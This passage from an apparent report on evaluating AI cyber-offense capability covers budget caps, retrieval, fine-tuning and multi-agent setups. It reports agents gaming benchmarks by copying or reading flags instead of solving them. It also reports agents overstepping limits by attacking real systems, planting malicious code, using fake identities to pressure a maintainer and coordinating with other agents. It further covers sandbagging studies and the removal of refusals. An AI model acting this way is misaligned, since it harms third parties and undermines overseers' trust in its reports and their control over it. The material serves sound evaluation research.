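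A spending cap can change the gap between models and might also change their ranking. With $0.80 per puzzle, Claude Opus 4.8 solved 56%, about 20 points behind DeepSeek v4 Flash. With the full $2.10, it solved 74% and trailed by 12 points. GPT-5.5 gained less than 3 points from the higher limit because it had already solved most puzzles cheaply. The three models ranked the same at both limits, but Opus 4.8 might have overtaken DeepSeek v4 Flash with a still higher limit. Prices also change, so a later test with the same dollar limit may allow far more work.

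*ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark that asks agents to turn known software flaws into working attacks, stops each run after two hours. Lee and Brumley point out that the number of turns its models took in that time varied about eightfold. Some of that variation was due to differences in the speed of each company's servers.

No cap is neutral, so the choice depends on the test's purpose. A spending cap suits estimates of what an attacker with a given budget could do, while a generous token or turn cap suits tests of what a model can do at all. With either cap, the evaluator can log the turns, tokens, money and time used in every run, then calculate the score at any lower limit. This works best if the agent isn't told its budget, as in the runs by Kassianik and colleagues, because an agent given its remaining budget may change how it works as the budget runs out.

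The logs also show whether the cap was high enough. McFadyen and colleagues measure how steeply the score y is still rising at the cap:

slope = (y at the cap − y at half the cap) / log₁₀(2)

McFadyen and colleagues treat a score as having plateaued if it rises by less than 1 point per tenfold increase in token budget. A model that scores 60% at 25 million tokens and 63% at 50 million is gaining about 10 points per tenfold increase, so it has not plateaued. Readers can't make this check if the budget is missing, and 42 of the 61 published sources that McFadyen and colleagues examined for their non-cyber benchmarks gave no token limit.

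## Retrieval and web access

Retrieval gives a model new material to read, while a bigger budget lets it work longer with what it already has. The effect of retrieval is hard to measure because the retrieved material can include the answer to the test.

### How RAG works

Retrieval-augmented generation has six steps. The first two happen before the model sees the task.

1. Split: software cuts the documents into passages short enough to fit in a prompt. Shao, Xi and colleagues (2025), in *CRAKEN*, let neighbouring passages overlap by about 2% of their length, so that text near a boundary is less likely to lose its context.
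2. Index: an embedding model converts each passage into a list of numbers. Passages on similar subjects get similar lists.
3. Query: the software or the model writes a search query based on the task.
4. Fetch: the embedding model converts the query in the same way, and the software picks the passages whose numbers are closest to it.
5. Insert: the software adds those passages to the model's context.
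6. Answer: the model carries on with the task, using the passages if it finds them helpful.

The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (|q| × |d|)

Here q and d are the lists of numbers for the query and the passage. The result is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common.

An agent can search many times in one run. *Measuring and Augmenting Large Language Models for Solving Capture-the-Flag Challenges* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes CTFAgent, a system that searches at two stages. When the model opens a code file, CTFAgent uses the code as the query and returns the two closest notes about known weaknesses. It searches again when the model proposes an attack, using the proposal as the query. CRAKEN uses a language model to grade the retrieved documents, write a hint from them and check the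 hint against them. If the documents are irrelevant or the hint doesn't answer the query, CRAKEN rewrites the query and tries again.

The documents can come from a curated corpus, the open web or live code repositories. A curated corpus is a fixed collection, so the evaluator can remove test answers from it beforehand. CRAKEN's main corpus contains 1,298 write-ups explaining how people solved past puzzles. Shao and colleagues left out every write-up from CSAW, the competition that their test puzzles came from. Open web search covers far more, but the evaluator can't remove test answers from the web. With live access to code repositories, an agent can read a program's current source code and its developers' latest fixes, along with any benchmark answers posted there.

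### Where retrieval fails

Suppose a search returns useful text on a share h of the tasks and raises the success rate there by g points. On the other tasks it returns unhelpful text, which distracts the model and lowers the success rate by d points. The overall change in the score is

h × g − (1 − h) × d

If retrieval raises scores by 10 points on 40% of tasks (g = 10, h = 40%) and lowers them by 5 points on the rest (d = 5), the average score rises by only 1 point.

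One cause of unhelpful text is a bad query. A model that misidentifies a program's weakness will search for the wrong thing and may retrieve well-written but irrelevant advice. Ji and colleagues used 1,996 questions in two formats to test how well models match techniques to situations. GPT-4o chose the right technique from a list 88% of the time, but produced it without a list only 51% of the time. Guessing explains little of this gap, since correcting the 88% score for guessing among four options still leaves about 84%. CTFAgent uses the code as the first query, so the model doesn't have to name the weakness before searching for it.

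Searches also return irrelevant passages. In CRAKEN, only 43.8% of retrieved documents passed the relevance check, and 72.7% of generated hints failed the check against the documents. Adding more material to the corpus can make results worse. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 19% of the puzzles without retrieval, 21% with the write-ups alone, and 15.5% when the corpus also included code samples and attack scripts.

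Even relevant text takes up room in the context and costs money. With the same limit of $3 per puzzle, retrieval raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's average cost per solved puzzle from $0.52 to $0.68. On hard puzzles, the searches could use up money that the agent needed for solving. The score also depended on which part of the system received the text. CRAKEN uses one model instance to plan and others to carry out the steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 17% when the planner received the retrieved text and 21% when the others did.

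### Scores with and without retrieval

The table below gives controlled comparisons on CTF puzzles. InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 relatively easy puzzles, and NYU CTF Bench is a harder set of 200. The last row comes from *CTFusion* (Lee, Bae and Yun, 2026), which added open web search to an existing agent and tested it on 180 of the NYU puzzles. The other rows use a curated corpus.

| Study | Model | Puzzles | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
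|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | InterCode-CTF | 59% | 73% |
| Ji and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | NYU CTF Bench | 6.5% | 9% |
| Shao and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | NYU CTF Bench | 19% | 21% |
| Shao and colleagues | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | NYU CTF Bench | 17.5% | 18.5% |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4o | NYU CTF Bench | 10.5% | 11.5% |
| Shao and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | NYU CTF Bench | 13.5% | 11.5% |
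| Shao and colleagues | DeepSeek V3 | NYU CTF Bench | 3% | 2% |
| Lee and colleagues | Average of three models | NYU CTF Bench (180) | 12.6% | 24.1% |

The 14-point gain on InterCode-CTF is the only one from a curated corpus that is clearly too large to be chance. In CRAKEN, each puzzle is worth half a percentage point, so Claude 3.5 Sonnet's gain amounts to four puzzles. If rerunning the same setup changed the outcome of 10% of the puzzles, the number solved would typically shift by four or five. Across all five models, retrieval added a net two solved puzzles out of 1,000. A version of CRAKEN that also searched a graph of related concepts raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score to 22%, only six puzzles above its score without retrieval.

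These results can't settle whether gains from a curated corpus shrink as models learn more in training. Shao and colleagues conclude that stronger models benefit more from added knowledge, but GPT-4.1 is a counterexample in their own data. It beat GPT-4o without retrieval and lost ground with it. All of these models are long out of date, and there seem to be no published comparisons of this kind for the leading models of late 2026. Retrieval probably adds less now on well-documented techniques, but it should remain as useful as before for private manuals and anything published after the model's training ended.

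### Finding the answer instead of solving the task

Web search nearly doubled the agent's score in the study by Lee and colleagues, but much of the gain came from copying. In the logs, the researchers found 63 cases in which the agent copied a flag from a public source and 8 in which it followed a write-up of the puzzle it was working on. In one run, the agent installed the benchmark's own software package and read the flag from it.

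Copying might explain the whole gain. If the search agent ran with the same three models as the original, its 24.1% corresponds to 130 successes out of 540 combinations of model and puzzle, compared with 68 without search. Removing all 71 cases would leave 59, fewer than without search. That is a worst case, because some of the 71 may have been repeated attempts at one puzzle, and the agent might have solved some of those puzzles without copying.

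Lee and colleagues don't count every search as cheating, since human players also look up techniques during competitions. On one puzzle, the agent read a general tutorial and then worked out the attack for itself. A version of the agent without search also solved that puzzle, so the tutorial wasn't necessary.

An agent can get a flag by looking it up, memorising it or solving the task:

- Looking up: the agent finds the answer during the run, for example in a public write-up.
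- Memorising: the model saw the answer in training (contamination) and recalls it.
- Solving: the agent works out the answer from the target, perhaps with the help of general knowledge it has learned or looked up.

Cutting off internet access prevents a model from looking most things up, but it doesn't stop the model from using what it has memorised. To test for memorisation, Lee and colleagues told two models to rely on their own reasoning and not use any knowledge of the specific puzzle. The success rate fell from 13.6% to 9.7%. This is weak evidence, because a model can't reliably ignore what it has learned, and because the instruction also ruled out "any pre-trained knowledge", which could have discouraged the models from using legitimate skills.

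Lee and colleagues also entered agents in five live competitions, whose puzzles had no published solutions yet. The average success rate was 6.3%, compared with 14.4% on the old puzzles. Competition ratings suggest the two sets were about equally difficult, but the team acknowledges that these ratings are too coarse to rule out a difference.

### Tracing 1,056 flags

*How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) uses a method called CTF-Abacus to examine how agents obtained their flags. The method turns the log of a run into a sequence of actions and results, then looks for the first real attack on the target and the first appearance of the flag. A flag that the target reveals after an attack counts as a genuine solve. If the flag first appears in the model's reasoning, a person decides whether the model derived it, remembered it or guessed it.

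They applied this to 1,435 attempts by six models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, on 240 puzzles from four benchmarks. The agents recovered 1,056 flags.

| How the agent got the flag | Share of recovered flags |
|---|---|
| It carried out an attack | 72.9% |
| It worked out the flag in its reasoning | 10.9% |
| Neither | 16.2% |

In most of the last group (151 cases), the flag was exposed somewhere the agent could read it without an attack. Only 17 cases involved web lookup or recall from memory. An exposed flag is a fault in the puzzle, and the evaluator can fix it by hiding the flag properly.

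Milner and colleagues used the same underlying agent as Lee and colleagues but found far fewer lookups, probably because Lee and colleagues had added a search tool and a prompt that made the agent begin each puzzle with a search. The models and most of the puzzles also differed, so comparing the two studies doesn't isolate the effect of the search tool.

Two of the cases began with a technical failure. DeepSeek V4 Pro couldn't download the file it needed, described the puzzle as "well-known" and produced the correct flag from memory. Claude Opus 4.8 couldn't reach its target, so it found the flag in a write-up in the competition organisers' public repository. An ordinary scoring program would count both as successes, although neither agent had attacked anything.

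When Milner and colleagues counted only flags that came from an attack, the models' scores fell by 17.4 to 22.6 points. This count also excludes flags that a model correctly worked out in its reasoning. Including them would reduce the average fall from about 21 points to 12.

Evaluators can't easily replace this kind of analysis with a quick search for suspicious commands. A keyword check flagged 28% of the genuine attacks and 29% of the unsupported recoveries, so it was almost useless for telling them apart. The same command can be part of a careful analysis or print an exposed flag, depending on what came before it. CTF-Abacus depends on the judgement of language models, but security researchers who rechecked 92 attempts agreed with 93.5% of its genuine solves.

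### The rebuilt ExploitBench

Contamination is also a concern for ExploitBench, on which GPT-6 Astra scored 100%. Socket describes one task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug and instead exploited a different one it recalled. The attack worked, so Astra showed a real ability, but the result is weaker evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar bug.

OpenAI built its newer version of the test from 20 serious bugs in Chrome's V8 engine, dating from June to August 2026, after Astra's training data ends. Astra scored 39.0% on the new set, and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.5%, down from 78.5% on the original.

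The 61-point drop for Astra doesn't measure how much it had memorised, because the scoring also changed. The new test requires the agent to run code of its choice, while the original score pools capabilities over several attempts. OpenAI notes that some of the new bugs may not allow a complete attack under the test's conditions, so a score of 100% may be impossible. It also attributes Sol's 5.5% to the limit of 300 turns, and reports 11.5% for a run that hit fewer limits.

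A cleaner test would be to run a capable model trained before any of the bugs became public on both sets, with the same scoring and budget. Any drop in that model's score between the sets would reflect a difference in difficulty, and a larger drop for Astra would suggest contamination.

Astra's lead over Sol doesn't seem to come only from memory, since Astra also did far better on the new bugs. It led again on FrontierCyber, Irregular's benchmark of current, real products with no planted weaknesses or set route to success. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for Sol. Some of these challenges can involve known weaknesses, but none has a published solution that a model could recall.

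### When lookup is part of the capability

In one FrontierCyber challenge, GPT-5.6 Sol had to run code outside a restricted environment. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-5.6 Sol Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, the model looked through the public repository of the software that enforced the restrictions. The developers had merged a bug fix 55 minutes before the run began. Sol identified the fix as a possible patch for a security hole that was still open in the installed version, and built an attack to exploit it. It captured the flag five hours after the merge. Users had to wait four days for a release containing the fix.

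The result still counts, even though the model looked up the lead. A fix in the repository showed where a weakness might be, but the model still had to recognise its importance and develop a working attack. A real attacker could have read the same fix at the same time.

One way to decide which lookups should count is to ask whether an attacker facing a comparable real target would have access to the same information. A recent fix, a product manual and an article about a general technique would all count. A write-up of the exact puzzle would not, because real targets don't come with solutions written for a competition. Published attack code for a known bug is harder to classify. Using it is legitimate when testing whether an agent can break into unpatched systems, but not when testing whether the agent can develop an attack itself.

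If such lookups count, a score depends on when the run takes place. Had Irregular started an hour earlier, the fix would not have been in the repository when the run began, and Sol might have failed or found another way in. Another evaluator can repeat the run only by restoring both the old software and the repository as it was that day.

### What open access costs

Internet access also lets agents act on systems outside the test. AISI's *Incident Report*, from August 2026, describes 122 runs of seven models on two cyber ranges. AISI had allowed internet access so that agents could download tools, as a human attacker would, and had turned off the developers' cyber safeguards. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two.

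In the most serious case, an agent tried to add malicious code to a public software project and created fake identities to pressure a maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of resulting harm, but wrote that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. Errors in some task prompts had led agents to treat the tasks as unsolvable within the rules. These errors can't fully explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in runs with correct instructions.

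The incident also made some runs depend on others, so formulas that assume independent attempts would give misleading results. One agent posted public messages on GitHub offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts and files it had left behind.

AISI paused its highest-risk cyber tests. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 1 October 2026) reports that AISI had tightened its internet controls, introduced live monitoring and reassessed how it designs tests, and could resume most of its evaluations. Agents no longer get internet access by default, and teams must justify any request for it.

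Telling an agent to stay offline does not always keep it offline. Socket reports an AISI experiment that tested GPT-6 Astra in a simulated environment with apparent internet access. Astra attacked simulated outside projects in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't say whether it could use the internet, and attacked them in 2 of 500 when the instructions prohibited internet use. It often recognised that the environment might be simulated, so these rates may not carry over to real systems.

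Evaluators also need to check that offline tests have no internet access. OpenAI disclosed in August that a configuration error had given models internet access during Irregular's CTF-style tests, which were supposed to be isolated. Irregular acknowledged in *Addressing Recent Incidents* that unintended access had led some models to take offensive actions against real systems. The secure-email company Paubox describes another incident in which OpenAI's models got online during ExploitGym testing and identified the model-sharing site Hugging Face as a likely source of information about the benchmark.

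A fully offline test can't measure whether an agent would find a newly published fix, fetch a tool it lacks or research an unfamiliar product. Evaluators can partly make up for this by installing common tools beforehand and giving the agent saved copies of relevant websites and repositories. In Irregular's case, a copy of the repository made just before the run would have contained the fix that gave Sol its lead, and other evaluators could have used the same copy later.

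However, the choice of what to save can give the agent a hint. If the evaluator saves only the repository with the relevant fix, the agent has far less to search than a real attacker would. A larger collection is more realistic, but it takes more work to assemble and is more likely to contain answers to the test. Evaluators can't use a saved copy to measure how quickly an agent would notice a fix that developers publish while the agent is working.

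## Fine-tuning

Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, so its effects carry over to every later run, whereas documents and web pages affect the model only while they are in its context. Fine-tuning can raise a cyber score by tens of points, but the higher score alone doesn't show whether the model has learned anything new.

### How training changes the weights

In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns from worked examples, or demonstrations. For an agent, a demonstration is usually the full record of a successful run. Software gives the model the record up to some point and checks what probability p the model assigns to the token that comes next. The error for that token, called the loss, is

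loss = −ln(p)

A token the model gave a 90% probability has a loss of about 0.1, and one it gave a 1% probability has a loss of about 4.6. The software then adjusts the weights slightly to lower the loss, so training has the most effect where the model would have written something else. Developers normally leave tool output out of the loss, because the model doesn't need to learn to write it. In *Feyospace-v1*, a report on training three security models, Li, W and colleagues (2026) counted tool calls and final answers in full, reasoning at 80% and tool output not at all.

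Reinforcement learning needs no demonstrations, only tasks with answers that a program can check. The model attempts each task several times and the program gives each attempt a reward. Training then makes the better attempts more likely and the worse ones less likely. The strength of the push for attempt i is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄

where rᵢ is the attempt's reward and r̄ is the average reward over all attempts at that task. Normann, Happe and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Local Security Agents*, made eight attempts per task, with a reward of 1 for success and −1 for failure, plus small adjustments for speed and malformed tool calls. If two of the eight attempts succeed, the average is −0.5, so each success gets a push of +1.5 and each failure −0.5.

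If all eight attempts fail, every push is zero (apart from the small adjustments) and the model learns almost nothing from the task. A model that succeeds 1% of the time will succeed at least once in only about 8% of groups of eight attempts. Normann and colleagues therefore began with supervised training, so that the model would already succeed fairly often when reinforcement learning started.

### Three effects in one score

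A score can rise after fine-tuning because the model has stopped refusing, because it now does reliably what it could already do, or because it has learned a new skill. An evaluator can partly separate these effects by testing several versions of the model in the same harness with the same budget. Here is an invented example:

| Version tested | Score | Gain over the previous version |
|---|---|---|
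| Released model, safeguards on | 20% | |
| The same model, safeguards off | 28% | 8 points from removing refusals |
| Safeguards off, trained on a few demonstrations | 40% | 12 points, probably from ability already present |
| Safeguards off, trained on thousands of tasks | 55% | 15 points, probably from new skill |

The first gain is the easiest to measure if the developer supplies a version of the model without safeguards, because testing that version shows the score without refusals. Counting refusals gives only a range for that score.

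"Safeguards off" can mean that filters outside the model are disabled, which leaves the weights unchanged, or that trained refusals have been removed, which requires changing the weights. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint test by the British institute and its US counterpart, reports that the closed US models ran with "system-level safeguards disabled". That wording leaves open whether refusals trained into the weights still lowered their scores.

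Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, isolated the effect of refusals for gpt-oss-120b, the larger of two open-weight models that OpenAI released in August 2025. They trained one version only to stop refusing, and its refusal rate on unsafe requests fell to nearly 0%. Because careless training can damage a model's other abilities, they checked that this version did as well as before on general benchmarks. Removing refusals made a large difference on one biology test, where the released model had scored zero because it refused, but brought no gain on the cyber tests, where the released model never refused.

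Training a model for cyber skill can also make it less likely to refuse harmful requests. Li and colleagues gave their three models harmful cyber requests before and after training, some in a single message and some over a longer conversation. The trained models were more likely to comply in five of the six comparisons. If a test includes tasks that the original model would have refused, part of the gain from training may come from greater compliance.

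Separating existing ability from new skill is harder. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) says that a model has a capability if some reasonable prompt elicits it. A prompt that supplies the capability itself, such as a translation prompt that includes a dictionary, isn't reasonable. Under this definition, a reasonable prompt that works shows that the model already had the ability, but failed prompts can't show that the model lacked it.

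A few demonstrations can show a model what kind of answer the evaluator wants, but they contain too little information to teach a complicated skill. A large gain from a few demonstrations is therefore good evidence that the model already had most of the ability. After training on thousands of tasks, a gain could come from existing ability or from new learning.

### Abilities that prompting misses

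Researchers can test whether fine-tuning recovers a hidden ability only if they know the model has one. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training them to answer well when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model when it didn't. They then tried to recover the full ability by fine-tuning the models without the password.

Greenblatt and colleagues hid a 7-billion-parameter model's coding ability by making it imitate a 1-billion-parameter model. On tasks like this that require long answers, fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance. MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions, required a few hundred demonstrations. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full written solution gives the model more to learn from than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

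When the demonstrations came from a weak model, the locked model recovered only part of its ability, however many it was trained on. This is a problem when testing for dangerous capabilities, because evaluators may have no good demonstrations of a skill that exceeds their own.

Reinforcement learning recovered most of the coding ability without good demonstrations. It did worse on mathematics, where the locked model imitated such poor answers that it rarely produced a correct one to reinforce.

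*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter et al., 2025) also used models of this kind, and *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black et al., 2025) turned the method into a contest. One team trained five models based on Llama 3.3 70B, some of which deliberately underperformed on certain tests. A second team had to identify which ones did.

Prompting didn't reliably bring out the models' hidden abilities, but training each underperforming model on a single correct demonstration from the affected test restored its full performance. Training the models not to refuse didn't help, nor did training them on demonstrations from tests where they weren't underperforming. A model can therefore attempt every task and still score below its ability, and training it not to refuse won't reveal this.

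The second team still misclassified three of the five models, partly because a demonstration sometimes raised the scores of honest models too. The method is therefore unreliable for catching deliberate underperformance. These errors matter much less if an evaluator only wants to measure capability, because the higher score is the better estimate whether or not the model was underperforming on purpose.

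In all of these experiments, researchers had hidden the ability on purpose. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that a password-locked model may follow a simple rule that training can easily undo, while an ordinary model might fail to show an ability for more complicated reasons. They had also trained their models to do the task well before locking them, which may have made the skill easier to recover than usual. In a toy experiment, models locked from the start of training needed two to four times as much data to unlock. One demonstration may therefore not be enough to bring out an ability that nobody hid deliberately.

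### Cyber models before and after training

Three studies of cyber fine-tuning give scores for the same model before and after training, in the same harness.

In *Cyber-Zero*, Zhuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained models on simulated hacking sessions. They collected 6,188 published write-ups of CTF puzzles and had one language model play the hacker while another, which could see the write-up, imitated the computer's responses. They produced 9,464 training records this way, without running the original puzzles. They left out write-ups from the competitions that their test puzzles came from.

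Li and colleagues used real test machines on a much larger scale. Their 164,269 training records covered ordinary programming, known software flaws, CTF puzzles and hardware devices. The researchers used only supervised training and tested the models on the 1,507 flaws in *CyberGym*.

Normann and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3 4B, to gain full control of a Linux machine from an ordinary user account. They tested it ten times on each of 12 scenarios, with a limit of 20 rounds. A round is one model reply plus any tool calls in it.

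| Study | Model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhuo and colleagues | Qwen3-32B | 323 CTF puzzles | 20.3% | 33.4% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | *CyberGym* | 9.8% | 51.3% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.5-122B-A10B | *CyberGym* | 29.1% | 50.1% |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3.8-27B | *CyberGym* | 54.5% | 63.2% |
| Normann and colleagues | Qwen3 4B | 12 Linux scenarios | 40.8% | 93.3% |

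Most of these gains are far too large to be due to chance. Qwen3-32B, for example, solved about 42 more puzzles after training. Nearly half were from InterCode-CTF, the easiest of the three puzzle sets, and only five were from Cybench.

In the study by Li and colleagues, the model that had the highest score before fine-tuning improved the least. A likely reason is that its developer had already trained it on similar work. Li and colleagues also checked how often Qwen3.6-35B-A3B submitted more than one answer on 200 of the *CyberGym* tasks. It did so on 24.5% of them before training and 3.5% afterwards, so its gain didn't come from guessing more often.

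The same training had less effect on harder tasks, and none of the three models reached the top two tiers of ExploitBench. In a separate experiment, Li and colleagues trained a fourth model specifically to turn flaws into working attacks. Its share of ExploitBench's flags rose from 13% to 19%, and it reached the middle tier on two bugs, up from none, but it still didn't reach the top two tiers.

Fine-tuning can also lower a cyber score. Li and colleagues compared Qwen3.5-35B-A3B with two models that other developers had made from it, mainly for coding. The original solved 19.7% of the puzzles in NYU CTF Bench, one derivative solved 23.4%, and the other solved 4.8%.

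These scores are already out of date. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), an October report on two models by the Chinese company Xiaomi, gives *CyberGym* scores of 94.0% and 95.1%, after corrections to some faulty tasks. Xiaomi's previous model scored 40.0%. The increase doesn't measure the effect of cyber training, because security tasks made up only 4% of the reinforcement learning and other parts of development may have changed too.

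### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before OpenAI released gpt-oss, Wallace and colleagues tried to find out how dangerous a skilled attacker could make it. They assumed the attacker had good training software and at least a million dollars for computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

The cyber training used reinforcement learning on 264 CTF challenges, with a command line and a web browser. Sites with solutions to the challenges were blocked. The model was then tested on harder, professional-level challenges held out of training, and on five cyber ranges.

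The trained model did slightly better than the original on the professional puzzles, but the difference was within the margin of error. No version of gpt-oss scored higher than OpenAI's o3, the only comparison model in the cyber tests. On the ranges, all the models scored 0% unless they received hints, so the runs without hints couldn't show whether training had helped.

Wallace and colleagues also tried supervised training and a harness in which the model proposed several next steps and picked the best. Neither added more than four points. Repeated attempts helped more, but the team estimated that solving 75% of the professional set would take 367 attempts per puzzle.

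They give several reasons for the small gain. The original model never refused the cyber tasks, and browsing helped it make progress only 4% of the time. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as poor time management and giving up too soon, which OpenAI had already worked on in earlier training. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisory group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach "High" cyber capability, the level at which OpenAI requires stronger protection.

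This is reasonable evidence about gpt-oss with this training recipe, but weaker evidence about the most that fine-tuning could have achieved. The training set was small and, as Wallace and colleagues acknowledge, contained no previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used a simple harness, and they cite earlier versions of work such as *Incalmo* as evidence that a more elaborate one could have helped.

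The choice of comparison model also limits the conclusion. For biology, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with three other open-weight models to see whether releasing gpt-oss would add to what attackers could already download. They did not make this comparison for cyber. The trained model scored below o3, a closed model of the time, but that does not show whether it was ahead of other open models.

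### What can inflate a training gain

#### Training tasks that resemble the test

A model may have trained on the exact test task, on a different task of the same kind, or on nothing like it. Normann and colleagues tried to distinguish these cases. Their software generated new training scenarios and excluded the passwords, file locations and programs that appeared in the test. Ten of the 12 test scenarios involved a kind of weakness that also appeared in training. Another was so simple that the model solved it before fine-tuning. The last involved a kind of weakness that the researchers had kept out of training.

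The trained model succeeded in every run on the first 11 scenarios and in 2 of 10 on the last. With only ten runs of that last scenario, the true success rate on it could be anywhere from about 6% to 51%, but the drop is large. The overall score of 93.3% therefore depends on the mix of tasks. If half the scenarios had been unfamiliar, with the same 20% success rate, the score would have been about 60%.

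The researchers think the base model knew too little about that kind of weakness. Gemma 4 31B, a larger model without the special training, solved the scenario every time. If they are right, the training made the model much better at using what it already knew but added little new knowledge.

In almost 70,000 of the practice environments that Li and colleagues built, the model had to reproduce known flaws in real software, which is also what *CyberGym* tests. They excluded code projects that appear in public benchmarks from their ordinary programming tasks, but they don't mention doing so for the flaw-reproduction tasks. Some of the gain on *CyberGym* could therefore come from flaws that the models had already practised on. The CTF gains were smaller on average, at 7 to 13 points.

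Longer training can make a model worse at new tasks. In all four versions of Normann and colleagues' reinforcement learning, the success rate stayed high on the training tasks but eventually fell on new ones. In the version that rewarded finishing in fewer rounds, the success rate on new tasks fell from 90% to 75%. The model had started trying familiar attacks before it had any evidence that they would work.

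#### Learning the harness

A model also learns how to use a particular harness from its training records. Zhuo and colleagues wrote their records in the format of the harness they used for testing. One of their starting models, a coding model with 7 billion parameters, scored 0% on every puzzle set because it couldn't follow the harness's instructions. After training, it scored 16.7%. A general model of the same size from a related family scored 10.8% without any training, which suggests that much of the coding model's gain may come from learning to use the harness.

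The wording of the prompt can have a similar effect. When Normann and colleagues reran their tests with three prompts, the original Qwen3 4B scored 42.1% with the detailed prompt from the earlier tests and 21.7% with a minimal one, while the trained model scored between 88.3% and 91.7% with all three. Training therefore appears to have added at least 46 points with the detailed prompt and at least 66 with the minimal one. Comparing a trained model with a badly prompted original exaggerates the effect of training.

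An evaluator can check for this by testing both versions in a second harness that was not used in training. The MiMo developers did this for coding, training in four simple harnesses and testing in three others, including Codex and Claude Code. The average score in those three rose from about 50% to 66%, so much of the skill carried over. Published cyber studies rarely include this check.

#### No control for extra attempts

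Training costs money that an evaluator could instead spend on more attempts with the original model. Suppose training costs T, one attempt costs t with the trained model and b with the original, and someone will use the model on N tasks. For the same total cost, the original model could make k attempts at each task:

k = (T / N + t) / b

Normann and colleagues estimate that training their final model cost about $121. Their figures imply that an attempt cost about $0.0020 with the trained model and $0.0017 with the original. For the cost of training the model and running it once on each of 120 tasks, the original could attempt each task about 600 times, but with a million tasks that falls to slightly more than once. An attacker who trains agents on a fixed budget faces the same choice between training and making more attempts with the original model.

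The strongest evidence that training added a new skill is success on tasks that the original model can never solve, even with 600 attempts.

Zhuo and colleagues ran a partial version of this control. They gave two of their models between one and five attempts per puzzle, before and after training, and the trained versions did better at every number of attempts. A few retries therefore don't remove the gap, but the test doesn't show how the original models would do if the money spent on training were spent on running them instead.

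A tight limit on rounds can have a similar effect to a missing control. DeepSeek V3.2, which did not receive Normann and colleagues' training, succeeded in 52.5% of runs within 20 rounds and 92.5% within 60. They trained their own model with a 20-round limit and a bonus for speed. With a limit of five rounds, it beat Claude Opus 4.7 by 78.3% to 66.7%, although Opus solved everything within 20. Their model had partly learned to finish quickly, and a test with a short limit gives that more weight.

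### Open and closed weights

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can train it in these ways, and the training need not be expensive. Li and colleagues describe themselves as an independent team of seven people. AISI notes that people with access to the weights can often easily reverse a model's training to refuse, and that a developer can't recall a model after releasing it. To estimate the worst case, evaluators should therefore test a version without refusals as well as the released model and, if they can afford it, a version with cyber training.

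Outsiders can change a closed model's weights only if the company sells fine-tuning as a service or someone steals the weights. Most attackers will have to use the model with its safeguards on, so testing it that way is the best guide to what they can do. Testing it with the safeguards off shows what it could do if they failed. Only the developer can provide that version, and outside evaluators also need the developer's permission to try fine-tuning.

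Comparisons between open and closed models often leave out the fine-tuning that only open weights allow. UK AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in July 2026, shortly before the planned release of its weights. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the cyber tasks, and the closed US models had their system-level safeguards off, so refusals probably had little effect on the comparison. Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 steps on The Last Ones, compared with 28.5 for the most capable US models. On ExploitBench, it never ran code of its choice, while the leading models did so on an average of 20 of the 41 bugs.

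The assessment reports no cyber fine-tuning of Kimi K3, so the model's scores are a lower bound on what someone with the weights could get from it. AISI estimated that the best open-weight models it tested in mid-2026 were 4 to 7 months behind the closed frontier, but it made no special effort to improve their performance, so the gap could be shorter for an attacker willing to train an open model.

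## Several agents working together

Splitting a hacking task among several model instances often raises the score. It usually also uses more attempts and more tokens, and either can raise the score without any coordination. An evaluator who wants to know whether coordination helped has to separate its effect from that of the extra attempts and tokens.

### How teams divide the work

In a planner-executor team, one model instance plans the attack and delegates tasks to others. *D-CIPHER* (Udeshi, Shao and colleagues, 2025) uses this design for CTF puzzles. The planner explores the puzzle briefly and writes a task description. The software then starts an executor with an empty history, which carries out the task and returns a summary. The planner receives the summary but not the executor's commands or their output. Each new executor receives only the information about earlier work that the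 planner includes in its task description.

Other teams give each instance a specialist role. In the largest system tested in *Autonomous LLM Agents & CTFs* (Bouchari, Boffa and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes an attack plan, an executor proposes each command with a reason, and an evaluator scores the reason before the command runs. If the score is low, the command is blocked and the executor receives written feedback, up to three times per command.

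Agents can also work in parallel without communicating. Nothing passes between them during the run, and software keeps the first or best result.

The last common arrangement is a shared noticeboard, or blackboard, where agents post findings for the others to read. An agent can post a finding without identifying which others need it, but the others use tokens reading posts that may not help them.

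### What separate contexts gain and lose

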